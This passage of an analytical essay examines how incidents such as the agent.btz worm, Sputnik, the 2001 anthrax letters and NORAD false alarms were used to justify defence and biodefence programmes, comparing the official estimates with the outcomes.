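The programme only partly matched the war. The United States had withdrawn its troops from Korea in 1949, and a garrison there might have discouraged the invasion. But much of the buildup went elsewhere. The United States sent divisions to Germany and paid for new aircraft carriers, a radar line in the Arctic and the largest nuclear weapons plants yet built. Ojserkis argues that the administration mainly feared Soviet strength in Central Europe, and that the invasion persuaded it that Moscow was willing to let an ally use force. To justify a buildup in Germany by the invasion of Korea, Truman had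 to assume that the Soviet Union would take similar risks in Europe, against countries that the United States had already promised to defend. The invasion made that more believable but didn't prove it. Even so, the invasion was evidence of what the other side was prepared to do, which makes this inference far stronger than the one from a lost airliner to the MX.

### A thumb drive and a new command

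In October 2008 the Pentagon discovered a computer worm called agent.btz on its classified networks. William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, said someone in the Middle East had used a thumb drive to move data from an unclassified network to a classified one, according to a summary of his account by the Center for Homeland Defense and Security. A 2018 article reposted by Information Security News reports that the infection happened in Afghanistan, that Pentagon officials blamed Russian spies, and that the clean-up, Operation Buckshot Yankee, took roughly 14 months.

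The worm spread through removable drives, and the Pentagon's immediate remedy was to ban them, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Cyber Menace* reports. An earlier ban, if soldiers had obeyed it, would have prevented this infection from starting as it did.

After the breach, Defense Secretary Robert Gates reorganised the Pentagon's cyber forces in November 2008, and the Pentagon opened U.S. Cyber Command on 21 May 2010. *Lynn Notes Cyber Command's Significance* (Garamone, 2010) calls the command the latest in a series of steps and describes how it brought a loose group of task forces under one commander. Lynn later said the breach had taught the military that it had to treat cyberspace as a domain of warfare, like land or sea, and he gave this lesson as one reason for creating the command. This moderate claim is probably fair, because the task forces suggest that the Pentagon was already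 moving in this direction and the breach gave it a strong reason to complete the change.

Critics thought the incident was too minor to justify such a large response. SecurityWeek quotes Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos, who argued that agent.btz was neither sophisticated nor especially dangerous and doubted that a foreign intelligence agency was behind it. Turning off the Windows feature that automatically runs programs from an inserted drive would have stopped it. Wisniewski has a point about the worm, but if such a simple program could reach classified networks and take more than a year to remove, the Pentagon had a problem with how it managed its own computers, whoever wrote the program. A single command with authority over the networks is a plausible response to a slow, scattered clean-up, though an elaborate one for a worm that spread by thumb drive.

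Officials later used the breach to justify measures less closely related to it. In August 2010, three months after the command opened, Lynn officially disclosed the details and used them to argue for a new cyber strategy. According to Defense One's *The cyberattack that awakened the Pentagon* (2010), one of the strategy's five parts would extend military protection to critical civilian infrastructure, although Lynn said that the Department of Homeland Security would stay in charge there. Power companies may well have needed the help, but an infected military laptop is poor evidence of that, because Buckshot Yankee exposed a weakness inside the Pentagon.

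### In defence of ready plans

Politicians accused of exploiting a disaster can fairly reply that large plans have to be drawn up beforehand, because public attention lasts for weeks or months and nobody can design a satellite network or a military command in that time. The White House could offer GPS to airlines fifteen days after the shootdown of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 only because engineers had planned an open signal almost a decade earlier. If governments refused every proposal that was older than the event, they would be left with whatever their staff could improvise before public attention faded.

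Advocates who have argued openly for a plan for years are easier to hold to account than those who produce one overnight. Opponents have had time to study the plan's drawbacks, and the original reasons for it are on record. By 1983 members of Congress knew the arguments for and against the MX missile well, which may be why Reagan's speech about the Soviet downing of a Korean airliner changed so few of their votes.

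The reply is an argument for having plans ready, but not for choosing one plan over another. Ready plans come mostly from organisations that can afford to employ people to write them, and those organisations tend to propose more of what they already do. An air force will usually have a missile programme to propose. Better communication between military radar stations and civilian controllers may have no comparable sponsor, even when it would do more to prevent a lost airliner from being mistaken for a spy plane.

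## From one event to an estimated gap

A government deciding how many missiles to buy needs some idea of how many its rival has or will soon have. In the 1950s American officials had few ways to count Soviet weapons, so they reasoned from the little they could see, such as bombers over Moscow in July 1955 and a satellite in October 1957. These were surprising displays of capability rather than safety incidents, but advocates of a buildup have to make the same kind of inference after an accident, and the secret estimates from the 1950s are now public.

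### Ten bombers over Moscow

At its 1955 Aviation Day display, the Soviet air force flew the M-4, a four-engined jet bomber that Western analysts called the Bison. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of the agency's Soviet estimates, the same ten aircraft apparently flew past more than once in different formations, and observers thought they had seen at least twenty. Some of any air force's planes are always under repair, so twenty in the air suggested up to forty in all. The American Conservative's *‘Missile Gap’ Redux*, an opinion piece, describes the same trick but gives the count as ten aircraft followed by eighteen.

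Analysts made a bigger mistake than counting planes twice when they took the air show as a sign of rapid mass production and projected that production forward. In 1954 they had expected about 100 Soviet jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. In March 1956 they forecast 400 Bisons by that date, plus 300 of the propeller-driven Bears. This assumed a total output of about 700 Bisons, or roughly fifteen a month. The only factory making them never built more than three or four a month. In April 1958 the analysts put the whole heavy bomber force at 100 to 125, much closer to their forecast from before the air show than to the 1956 one.

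The 1956 estimate had warned that the available intelligence was insufficient to judge the planned size of the Soviet bomber force with confidence. Congress still gave the Air Force about $900 million more that year than President Dwight Eisenhower had requested, much of it for bombers.

### What Sputnik showed

In *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, Ryan and Keeley describe the first satellite as an aluminium sphere slightly larger than a basketball, and its launch on 4 October 1957 as a psychological shock to the American public. Government analysts had less reason to be surprised, because they had written in March 1957 that the Soviet Union could orbit a satellite that year and would probably try to be first.

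CIA analysts worried more about the rocket that launched the first Sputnik than about the satellite. *The Soviet ICBM Program*, a secret CIA estimate from December 1957, estimated that launching the 185-pound satellite took engines about as powerful as those of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. The smallest rocket that could have launched the satellite could also have carried a 2,000-pound warhead about 3,800 to 4,500 nautical miles. The second Sputnik, launched on 3 November, weighed six times as much, which suggested a rocket at least as powerful.

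Sputnik was thus good evidence about Soviet engines but much weaker evidence of a usable weapon. A satellite can miss its intended orbit by a margin that would be unacceptable in a missile, and the analysts assumed that Soviet planners wanted half their missiles to land within five nautical miles of the target. Sputnik also did not have to survive re-entry, as a warhead must, and it gave no evidence about missile production. The analysts knew of only four firings from the new test range, and the intelligence director of the Joint Staff thought the first two had been rehearsals for the satellites.

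The same estimate nevertheless included a timetable in which the Soviet Union would probably have up to ten prototype missiles sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. It could have 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. In March, the analysts had not expected a working missile before 1960 or 1961.

The authors set the threshold for a "substantial" capability "arbitrarily" at 500 in a footnote, then calculated how soon Soviet factories and crews could reach it. The figure was not based on any evidence about Soviet plans, but a reader who saw only the conclusion could easily mistake the calculation for a finding about them.

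### The Gaither report

The best-known American response to this danger began before Sputnik as a study of civilian shelters. The National Security Council authorised the study on 4 April 1957, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. H. Rowan Gaither Jr. chaired it, and more than ninety people took part. By the time the panel reported on 7 November, four days after the launch of the second Sputnik, it had turned the study into a review of how the United States could survive a nuclear war.

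The panel worried most about the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated the American nuclear bombers. An extract in Ruhr University Bochum's *Gaither Report, 1957* (1957) warns that the Soviet Union might be able to attack with ICBMs by 1959, and that SAC would be "almost completely vulnerable" to them under existing programmes. It calls the next two years critical. Gwertzman's *1957 Study Released by U.S*, in The New York Times, reports that the panel wanted an extra $19 billion for weapons and $25 billion for civil defence over five years. The United States was then spending roughly $40 billion a year on defence.

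According to the Council's minutes, archived online by the human-rights organisation ICAAD, the budget office replied that over five years the government could pay for the most urgent measures and still have a surplus. Adding the shelters would produce a deficit of $19 billion, and adding the panel's contingency items would raise it to $36 billion.

The urgent measures also depended least on the missile forecast. Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, told the Council that the panel's first concern was a surprise attack by the bombers the Soviet Union already had. Bombers parked on a few airfields are vulnerable to even a modest surprise attack. Better radar and crews ready to take off within minutes would help whether the Soviet Union had fifty missiles or five hundred. The case for building more American missiles to match a Soviet lead depended much more on the number.

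Eisenhower adopted much of the report's advice on warning and alert but rejected its large shelter programme. Newspapers had published the gist of the report by December 1957, but the text stayed secret until 1973, so the public could not check the reasoning behind its warnings until then.

### The shrinking forecast

National Intelligence Estimates are joint papers in which the CIA, the armed services and other agencies set out where they agree and disagree. The estimates of Soviet missile numbers fell in stages. The table compares the missile forecasts with the CIA history's figures for deployed Soviet launchers, and the bomber forecasts with a later American estimate.

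| Date of estimate | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March 1956 | 700 heavy bombers by mid-1959 | 100–125 in April 1958 |
| December 1957 | 500 ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | 4 launchers in mid-1960, 36 by 1962 |
| February 1960 | 35 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1960 | 4 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 in mid-1961 | 4 |
| August 1960 | 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA) or 200 (Air Force) in mid-1961 | 4 |
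| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers in mid-1961 | 4 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers at that date | 4 |

The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* gives an even lower count of two deployed Soviet missiles at the end of 1960.

The analysts of 1960 produced such large figures from very little direct evidence. In the August estimate, published in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, they admitted that they could not positively identify any operational launch sites apart from the test range, or any troops in training. They therefore asked how many missiles Soviet planners would want. In February, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, they had calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would very probably inflict severe damage on SAC's airfields and unprotected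 missile sites. They saw no sign of the crash programme this would require, and settled on an estimate of 140 to 200.

This method made the estimate of Soviet strength depend partly on a list of American targets. It also required the analysts to make assumptions about the accuracy and reliability of a missile they had never examined. By August they had conceded that the results varied too much with the assumptions to be a reliable guide.

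The Army's intelligence chief argued in a dissenting footnote that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". He was right, because a failed search is weak evidence when the searchers have seen little of the country but becomes stronger with each likely place they rule out.

The search for Soviet missiles had suffered a setback on 1 May 1960, when Soviet air defences shot down an American U-2 spy plane flown by Francis Gary Powers. One of his targets was a suspected missile base at Plesetsk. The CIA history describes it as the only operational ICBM launch site in the country then, so his photographs would probably have shown how few missiles there were. The United States stopped its flights over Soviet territory, but its first photographic satellites more than made up for the loss during the following winter. In the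 spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, reported that Moscow's claims about its missiles were a bluff.

The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* contains the corrected estimate of 21 September 1961. The analysts now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where they thought ICBMs most likely, and they had found only five confirmed or possible complexes. They attributed the low number to a Soviet decision, around 1958, to deploy few of the first missiles and wait for a smaller model. The first ICBM, the SS-6, was the same rocket that had put Sputnik into orbit. It was twice the size of its American counterparts, which made it an impressive satellite launcher but a poor weapon, and its crews could not keep it fuelled.

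The United States had 18 Atlas ICBMs in service in 1960. The Arms Control Association concludes that the United States never had fewer ICBMs deployed than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

### Why the estimates were so high

Many early figures described what the Soviet Union *could* build if it tried, but politicians compared them with what the United States *planned* to build. The Arms Control Association dates the shift away from these maximum figures to January 1960, when Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that he was presenting an estimate of the probable Soviet force for the first time. Even the probable figures were far too high, so the mismatched comparison was only part of the problem.

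Some of the estimators also had a stake in the answer. For mid-1963, the Air Force forecast 700 Soviet launchers, the director of the CIA 400, and the Army and Navy 200. The Air Force operated the American bombers and ICBMs, so it would gain most from a large Soviet bomber and missile threat. The Army and Navy competed with it for money. The Air Force also had a reason to expect a large force, because it believed Soviet leaders wanted decisive superiority rather than just deterrence. But in September 1961, after satellite photographs had persuaded most of the other agencies to accept 10 to 25 launchers, the Air Force still estimated about 50.

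Self-interest cannot explain the whole error. CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records the Army and Navy's 1960 forecast of 50 Soviet missiles in mid-1961. Those services had good reason to keep the figure low, yet their forecast was still more than ten times the actual number.

Senator John F. Kennedy had a different stake because he was running for president against Eisenhower's vice-president. In October 1960 he said on television that the Soviet Union was "going to be ahead of us" in missiles in the early 1960s. Official estimates at the time partly supported him, though according to the Arms Control Association he preferred the Air Force's numbers to what administration officials told him. In *The Missile Gap*, a sociology dissertation, Gresham (2015) argues that public concern after Sputnik was real and that interested groups then used it for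 their own ends. This seems more accurate than calling the missile gap a hoax or a simple mistake.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the error. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ballistic missiles, and in November he claimed that one factory had made 250 ICBMs in a year. He told his son that the number mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. Analysts could not ignore him, because earlier Soviet announcements of this kind had usually been true, including the August 1957 report of a successful ICBM test.

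Finally, secrecy on both sides made the error hard to correct. Soviet officials hid the real force because it was small. Eisenhower had photographs from the U-2, but until Powers was shot down he could not cite them without revealing that American aircraft were violating Soviet airspace. The photographs also covered too little of the country to prove that the missiles did not exist. He could only ask voters to trust his judgement as a former general.

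### How far the estimators were to blame

The analysts never hid how little they knew. The CIA's *Validity Study of NIE 11-6-54* (1957), a review of their earlier missile forecasts, called firm evidence "extremely meager". They printed dissents beside their conclusions and lowered their figures as evidence came in. The Soviet Union had built a long-range missile that worked, and nobody outside a small circle in Moscow could observe the decision not to deploy many of them. Underestimating the Soviet force was also more dangerous than overestimating it, because it might have left the bombers exposed to a surprise attack, whereas an overestimate would waste money.

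The agencies did not inflate every forecast. According to CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, they failed in the 1960s to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile numbers. The Soviet force had 1,527 ICBM launchers in October 1972, according to a later intelligence paper posted by The Black Vault, a document archive. Missing a buildup that large is hard to explain if the analysts wanted only to frighten Congress.

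The defence is weakest on the ranges. An honest range for mid-1961, drawn up in February 1960 without a single confirmed operational site, should have extended almost to zero. The published range of 140 to 200 suggested a precision that the evidence could not support. Every member of the board that approved it agreed that more than 200 was unlikely, but none argued that the true figure might be under ten. The greater danger of guessing too low was a good reason to protect the bombers against an unlikely threat, but it does not excuse describing that threat as likely.

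### What outlasted the correction

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that governments grow during a crisis and shrink afterwards, but remain larger than they would otherwise have been. He called this a ratchet. Testing the idea requires guessing what a programme would have cost without the crisis.

The missile programme kept growing after the new administration began to back away from the claim of a missile gap at a press briefing in February 1961. In March, Kennedy asked Congress for ten more Polaris missile submarines than Eisenhower had planned, and for the capacity to build Minuteman ICBMs twice as fast. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen in silos and 41 Polaris submarines. This at first seems more extreme than Higgs's ratchet, because most of the growth came after the correction.

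But the alarm does not fully explain the American missile buildup. The Atlas, Titan and Polaris programmes were all under way before Sputnik, and even the corrected estimate of September 1961 forecast 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963. By the late 1960s the Soviet force was large enough to justify keeping most of the American one. Alarm about the missile gap probably made the American programme larger and faster in its first years, and it made a smaller programme politically difficult. But the episode is poor evidence that the United States would otherwise have stopped at a few hundred missiles.

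The space programme fits Higgs's pattern better. Congress created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) in July 1958. The agency's budget passed 4 per cent of federal spending in the mid-1960s and fell to about 1 per cent by 1975, still far more than the small aeronautics committee it replaced had ever received. But Sputnik was only one cause of the increase, since Kennedy proposed the Moon landing six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first man in orbit in April 1961.

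Two smaller responses also lasted. The Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in February 1958 to run its space projects. Most of those projects moved to NASA and the armed services within about two years, but the Pentagon kept the agency for other research. The National Defense Education Act of September 1958 provided roughly $1 billion over four years for science, languages and student loans. The loans continued under other names until 2017.

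Shelters were the largest item in the Gaither report, but the United States never built them on anything like the scale proposed. Spending seems to stay high after an alarm passes only if an organisation already has staff, contracts and supporters in Congress by then. The shelter programme never gained these, whereas NASA had them within a few years.

Some of this spending was worthwhile regardless of what weapons the Soviet Union had. NASA launched weather satellites, and ARPA paid for the computer network that grew into the internet. Proposals for general federal aid to education had failed in Congress for years before Sputnik allowed supporters to argue that it would strengthen national defence. Results like these are the main reason politicians still speak fondly of a "Sputnik moment". They help justify the spending, but they don't make the estimate of Soviet missiles any more accurate.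 The value of a student loan didn't depend on that estimate, but the case for building a thousand Minutemen depended heavily on how many missiles the Soviet Union had or would soon build.

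## Programmes that grew after their own accidents

NASA and the Minuteman force grew in response to Soviet actions, but American biodefence, the effort to protect people against germ weapons, grew after an attack that the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) later traced to an American biodefence laboratory.

### The anthrax letters of 2001

In September and October 2001 someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to news organisations in New York and Florida and to two senators in Washington. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) reports that five people died and 17 others fell ill. Another 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution. The notes inside carried the date of the September 11 attacks and the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great", so the letters looked like a second attack by the same enemy.

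The spores in the letters belonged to the Ames strain, which scientists had isolated from a dead cow in Texas in 1981 and sent to the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) in Maryland. USAMRIID later shared the strain with other laboratories, so the strain alone did not identify the source. But when scientists grew spores from the letters, a few colonies looked different from the rest, and each odd type had its own mutations. The FBI commissioned tests for four of these variants and ran them on Ames samples from laboratories around the world. By 2007 it had concluded that the spores were grown from the contents of a single flask at USAMRIID, which the vaccine researcher Bruce Ivins had prepared in 1997. Agents then checked everyone with access to the flask and decided that Ivins had acted alone, partly because he had spent long evenings by himself in the laboratory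 before each mailing. He killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial.

The FBI had meanwhile asked the National Academies to review its science. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found the genetic link to the flask weaker than the Justice Department had stated. The results were consistent with the flask as the source but did not prove it, because the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, a possibility the FBI had not rigorously explored. The flask also could not have been the immediate source, since someone would have had to grow and purify new spores from it. The committee thought this could have taken from two or three days to several months, and it could not say how much skill it required. It offered no view on Ivins's guilt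 and did not examine the ordinary detective work, such as the records of his hours. USAMRIID remains the most likely source, but the scientific evidence alone does not establish that.

The Department of Justice also proposed a motive. By the summer of 2001, the anthrax vaccine Ivins was helping to rescue was failing potency tests, and managers were considering moving him to research on another disease. The Food and Drug Administration approved the vaccine within a few months of the attacks, although it did not meet the original potency standard. If the department is right, one employee arranged something like an orchestrated pretext, in Gibbs's sense, without the government's knowledge. But many scientists have failing projects, so the motive is weak evidence of who posted the letters. The letters' benefit to anthrax research is much better documented.

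### Money after the letters

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* added up spending across eleven departments and agencies, in millions of dollars. Fiscal year 2001 ended on 30 September, four days before officials announced the first anthrax case.

| Fiscal year | Total without BioShield | Project BioShield | Research programmes at the National Institutes of Health | Prevention |
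|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1,327 | – | 53 | 40 |
| 2002 | 4,970 | – | 198 | 76 |
| 2003 | 5,604 | – | 810 | 90 |
| 2004 | 6,321 | 885 | 1,821 | 115 |
| 2005 | 7,040 | 2,469 | 1,593 | 116 |
| 2006 | 6,722 | – | 1,604 | 114 |
| 2007 (estimate) | 6,222 | – | 1,610 | 122 |

Total spending nearly quadrupled in one year, and the research programmes grew more than thirtyfold in three years. Less than 2 per cent of the money went to prevention, which covers export controls, work with former Soviet weapons scientists and the rules on who may hold dangerous germs. If the FBI is right, prevention is the category closest to what went wrong.

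Project BioShield was a ten-year fund for buying drugs and vaccines that have almost no commercial market. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) reports that Congress gave it $5.6 billion, released in 2004, 2005 and 2009. The fund's largest early contract, worth about $877 million, was for a new anthrax vaccine of the type Ivins had worked on. The government cancelled the contract in 2006 after the manufacturer missed a deadline to start a trial.

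The letters were not the only reason for the increase. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, points out that spending on preparedness was already rising before 2002. September 11 had also made almost any defence against terrorism easier to fund. In *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a review of its own work, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which pays for most of the civilian research, credits both September 11 and the letters with expanding its programme.

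Health officials helped set the size of the bioterrorism budget. On 29 November 2001, two of the most senior told the Senate that the country needed $2.8 billion to prepare for bioterrorism, according to KFF Health News' *Federal Health Officials Say Nearly Two Times Funds Bush Requested Necessary*. One was Jeffrey Koplan, director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which would spend part of the money. President George W. Bush signed a $2.9 billion bill on 10 January 2002. By then, some experts already suspected a colleague of the anthrax attacks. The anthrax specialist Martin Hugh-Jones had told The Wall Street Journal in December, "We know this guy. One of us knows him."

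### More laboratories, more chances of an accident

American guidelines sort laboratories into four biosafety levels. Level 3 is for germs that can spread through the air and may kill, including anthrax in riskier experiments, and level 4 is for the most dangerous, such as Ebola. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, traced the growth of both kinds to the 2001 anthrax letters. According to its report *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), the number of level 3 laboratories registered with the CDC rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. For most of the previous fifty years, only two institutions had run level 4 laboratories. Seven level 4 laboratories were operating by June 2009, and planned construction would bring the total to 13.

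The level 3 figures begin three years after the attacks, cover only laboratories registered to hold certain germs and toxins, and may count either a room or a whole suite as one laboratory. A separate count of state public health laboratories shows 69 at level 3 in 2001 and 139 in 2003.

In GAO's *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), experts warned that every such laboratory carries a baseline risk from human error, and that the expansion would increase that risk. If each laboratory has the same small chance of an accident in a year, tripling the number of laboratories will about triple the number of accidents. The experts expected new laboratories to have a higher accident rate at first because their staff had less experience. Better training and inspection could lower the rate, but GAO found no agency responsible for assessing the combined risk, or even for knowing how many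 laboratories there were.

Accidents and lapses had already occurred: Texas A&M University had failed to report that workers had been exposed to dangerous germs, a new level 4 building at the CDC had lost power, and foot-and-mouth virus had escaped from the Pirbright research site in Britain. The 2009 report added the danger of insiders, citing the FBI's allegation against Ivins. More laboratories mean more people with access, and GAO noted that nobody had evaluated the cost or effectiveness of the screening programmes introduced since 2001 to identify untrustworthy employees. GAO recalled in later testimony, also titled *High-Containment Laboratories*, that in 2014 it had still found the oversight fragmented and dependent on self-policing.

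Scientists disagreed about the money and the rules. The Stanford microbiologist Stanley Falkow told Miller, in *Bioterrorism Research*, that the new focus on bioterrorism had upset him. In Bioterrorism Watch's *Biodefense gold rush raising concerns as labs rapidly increase*, Alan Pearson of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation compared the scramble for laboratory funds to a gold rush. The virologist Peter Palese opposed stricter rules, arguing in The Scientist's *Centralize biolab oversight* that they were driving good researchers away and would not stop a determined "mad scientist". He may be right about the determined scientist, but that is also a reason to limit how many people have access to the germs, which the expansion did not do.

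### The case for spending the money

Supporters of the expansion could point out that the response to the attacks had been too slow. An aide opened the letter to Senator Tom Daschle on 15 October, but the Brentwood centre, which had sorted Washington's mail, stayed open until 21 October. Two of its workers died of anthrax, the first on the day it closed. Between October and December, laboratories had to test more than 120,000 samples for anthrax. NIAID concluded that the country had too few secure laboratories for developing treatments. GAO accepted that the attacks had exposed major gaps, which existed whether the sender worked for al-Qaeda or the US Army.

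Much of the money also served other purposes. Of the $78.8 billion that Sell and Watson count for civilian biodefence between 2001 and 2014 (the 2014 figure is a budget request), $64.9 billion went to programmes with wider goals, such as helping hospitals handle a sudden surge of patients. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) describes programmes that had support from both parties and also covered natural epidemics and accidental releases. A country needs such programmes even if there is never another anthrax attack.

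Had the new programmes been in place, faster testing and earlier antibiotics might well have saved the postal workers, and a larger stock of medicines would have helped if the attack had been bigger. But the research laboratories would not have stopped the letters, and if the FBI is right, the spores came from a laboratory of this kind. Some new laboratories were probably needed to develop the medicines, but the unprepared response doesn't show that the country needed hundreds of them. GAO could find no government-wide estimate of how many would be enough.

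The growth did not reverse after the FBI named Ivins in August 2008. Civilian spending, excluding BioShield, rose from $5.5 billion that fiscal year to $6.0 billion the next, then settled at around $5.7 billion. By then universities, companies and state health departments all depended on the programme, and most of the reasons for it no longer had to do with the letters. USAMRIID itself was getting a new building, projected to cost about $1 billion.

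### Safer warheads as a reason for new ones

Weapons designers have argued more directly from accidents to new weapons, because their remedy changes the part that might fail. An American nuclear warhead contains a plutonium core surrounded by ordinary explosive, which normally squeezes the core evenly to start the nuclear reaction. In a crash or fire, the explosive might instead go off at a single point. A warhead is "one-point safe" if a detonation starting at any one point has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT.

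Even a one-point-safe warhead can scatter plutonium, as weapons did when American bombers crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. Insensitive high explosive makes this much less likely, because it very rarely detonates in a fire or on impact. But it holds only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional high explosive, so a warhead needs more of it. On a missile, the added weight reduces the range or the number of warheads.

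In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to review the safety of the arsenal. When they reported in December, only about a quarter of American warheads used the insensitive explosive. The panel was particularly concerned about the Trident II submarine missile. Its warheads contained ordinary explosive and sat around a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate, so an accident during loading might set off both. The panel wanted safety to count for more in future designs and questioned whether the country should keep missiles without the safer features.

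Supporters of nuclear testing then cited safety as a reason to continue, since an untested new design would be hard to trust. Congress partly accepted this argument in 1992. The law that suspended American tests allowed up to fifteen more, chiefly to make warheads safer, before a final halt in 1996. The government never carried them out. The armed services showed little interest in paying to rebuild the Trident warheads, and President Bill Clinton extended the suspension in 1993.

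Officials used the argument again for the Reliable Replacement Warhead. Congress started the programme in late 2004 to study parts that would be easier to build and maintain without testing. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American warheads, turned it into a plan for new warhead designs. In March 2007 the agency chose a design with insensitive explosive for some Trident missiles. Officials also promised that the warhead would last longer and be better protected against theft. Congress refused to fund the design work in December 2007 and again the following year, and the Obama administration dropped the programme in 2009.

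Many members wanted a new nuclear strategy before they would pay for a new warhead. The claim that existing warheads were wearing out had also weakened, because JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, had concluded in 2006 that the plutonium in most types would last at least a century. Without urgent worries about ageing, supporters had to justify much more of the plan on safety grounds, which was difficult.

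Insensitive explosive remedies a real fault, so this is a better argument than Reagan's use of a lost airliner to support the MX. But cheaper measures that required no new design addressed much of the same danger. The Navy could load a missile into the submarine first and attach the warheads afterwards, so that a fall from the crane would not involve both. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, so crews no longer kept them armed with nuclear weapons beside the runway, and he retired many older weapons. The case for a new design is strongest when the government has to replace a warhead anyway. NNSA makes this case for the W87-1, which will replace a land-based missile warhead that lacks insensitive explosive.

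Some of the concern about safety was sincere rather than a cover for new weapons. Robert Peurifoy, a weapons engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, spent years pressing the armed services to retire or refit their least safe bombs. The changes he wanted would have added no firepower, and the services resisted them because the work would cost money and take weapons out of service.

### False alarms at NORAD

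The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian organisation based in Colorado, watches for missile attacks. On 9 November 1979 its computers showed a large Soviet attack. Fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes. Data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system during testing.

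On 3 June 1980, screens at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed changing numbers of missiles. Bomber crews started their engines before officers again confirmed that the sensors had detected nothing. The same fault recurred three days later. NORAD constantly sent test messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip costing less than a dollar had replaced some of the zeros with twos, and the system had no adequate check for such errors.

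The repairs were modest given how much alarm the failures had caused. NORAD built a separate test centre for about $16 million so that engineers would no longer test software on machines connected to the live system. It also replaced the faulty chip, changed the test messages so they no longer resembled an attack, and added error checks. These measures addressed both failures directly, regardless of how old the main computers were.

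Critics in Congress used the alarms to argue for larger changes. GAO reported in 1981 that NORAD's computers were inadequate, partly because the Pentagon had made it adopt a standard model poorly suited to the job. In 1982 the House Committee on Government Operations titled its report *NORAD Computer Systems Are Dangerously Obsolete*. The computers' age and limits had some bearing on the first alarm, because NORAD had no separate system for testing. They had much less to do with the second, which better error checking could have prevented on the same machines. The Air Force began modernising NORAD's Colorado headquarters in 1981 and finished in the late 1990s, about a decade late.

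The false alarms explain much less of the wider programme. In October 1981 Reagan announced a plan to improve warning and command systems alongside new bombers and missiles. The improvements were mainly meant to keep those systems working during a Soviet attack, and officials in the Carter administration had already studied how vulnerable the systems were. Protecting a warning system's radio links from a nuclear blast does nothing to stop it reporting missiles that aren't there. The alarms gave advocates of modernisation a vivid example, but there is little reason to think Reagan's plan depended on them.

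### When the experts run the programme

In the anthrax investigation, the people who understood the evidence came from the same small field as the suspects. One microbiologist could name only about twelve researchers who might have made such pure spores. USAMRIID examined the letter to Daschle, and Ivins himself wrote a technical description of the spores in March 2002. The FBI had good reason to use USAMRIID, because few other places could have done the work. If the FBI was right to conclude later that Ivins sent the letters, he was helping to analyse his own spores.

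The same scarcity of expertise affects the choice of remedy. Health officials knew which medicines the country lacked, and weapons designers knew how their explosives behaved in a fire, so ignoring them would have been foolish. But NIAID, which reported a shortage of secure laboratories, would also fund the new ones, and designers who recommend a safer warhead expect their own laboratory to design it. They may be entirely sincere, but nobody with comparable knowledge has a strong reason to recommend a smaller programme, such as one that keeps anthrax in fewer buildings. AI companies that investigate their own models after an incident are in a similar position.

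However, insiders do not always ask for more. After the false alarms, Pentagon officials stressed that officers had caught each error in time, while congressional investigators argued hardest for new computers. A likely reason is that NORAD could not blame the Soviet Union for a faulty chip, so asking for better machines meant admitting that it had been relying on bad ones. Health officials did not face this problem in late 2001, when nobody had established where the anthrax spores came from. They could ask for money to counter bioterrorism without first explaining a failure of their own.

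An outside review can correct some of this if the reviewers have enough access. The National Research Council depended on documents the FBI chose to provide, and received another 641 pages only at the end of its study. GAO had wider access in 2009 and recommended that the National Security Advisor make a single body responsible for judging how many high-containment laboratories the country needed, but Congress had already paid for many of them.

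## How a rival reads an incident

When NORAD's screens showed missiles, American officers could check their own radars. A foreign government has no such access to another country's systems after an accident there. Its officials have to judge whether the event was an accident at all, and they usually start from what they already believe about the country responsible. They may mistake an error for an attack or a natural event for a secret weapon. Their suspicions may also be correct, because some accidents do come from weapons programmes that the other country has denied.

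### The embassy in Belgrade

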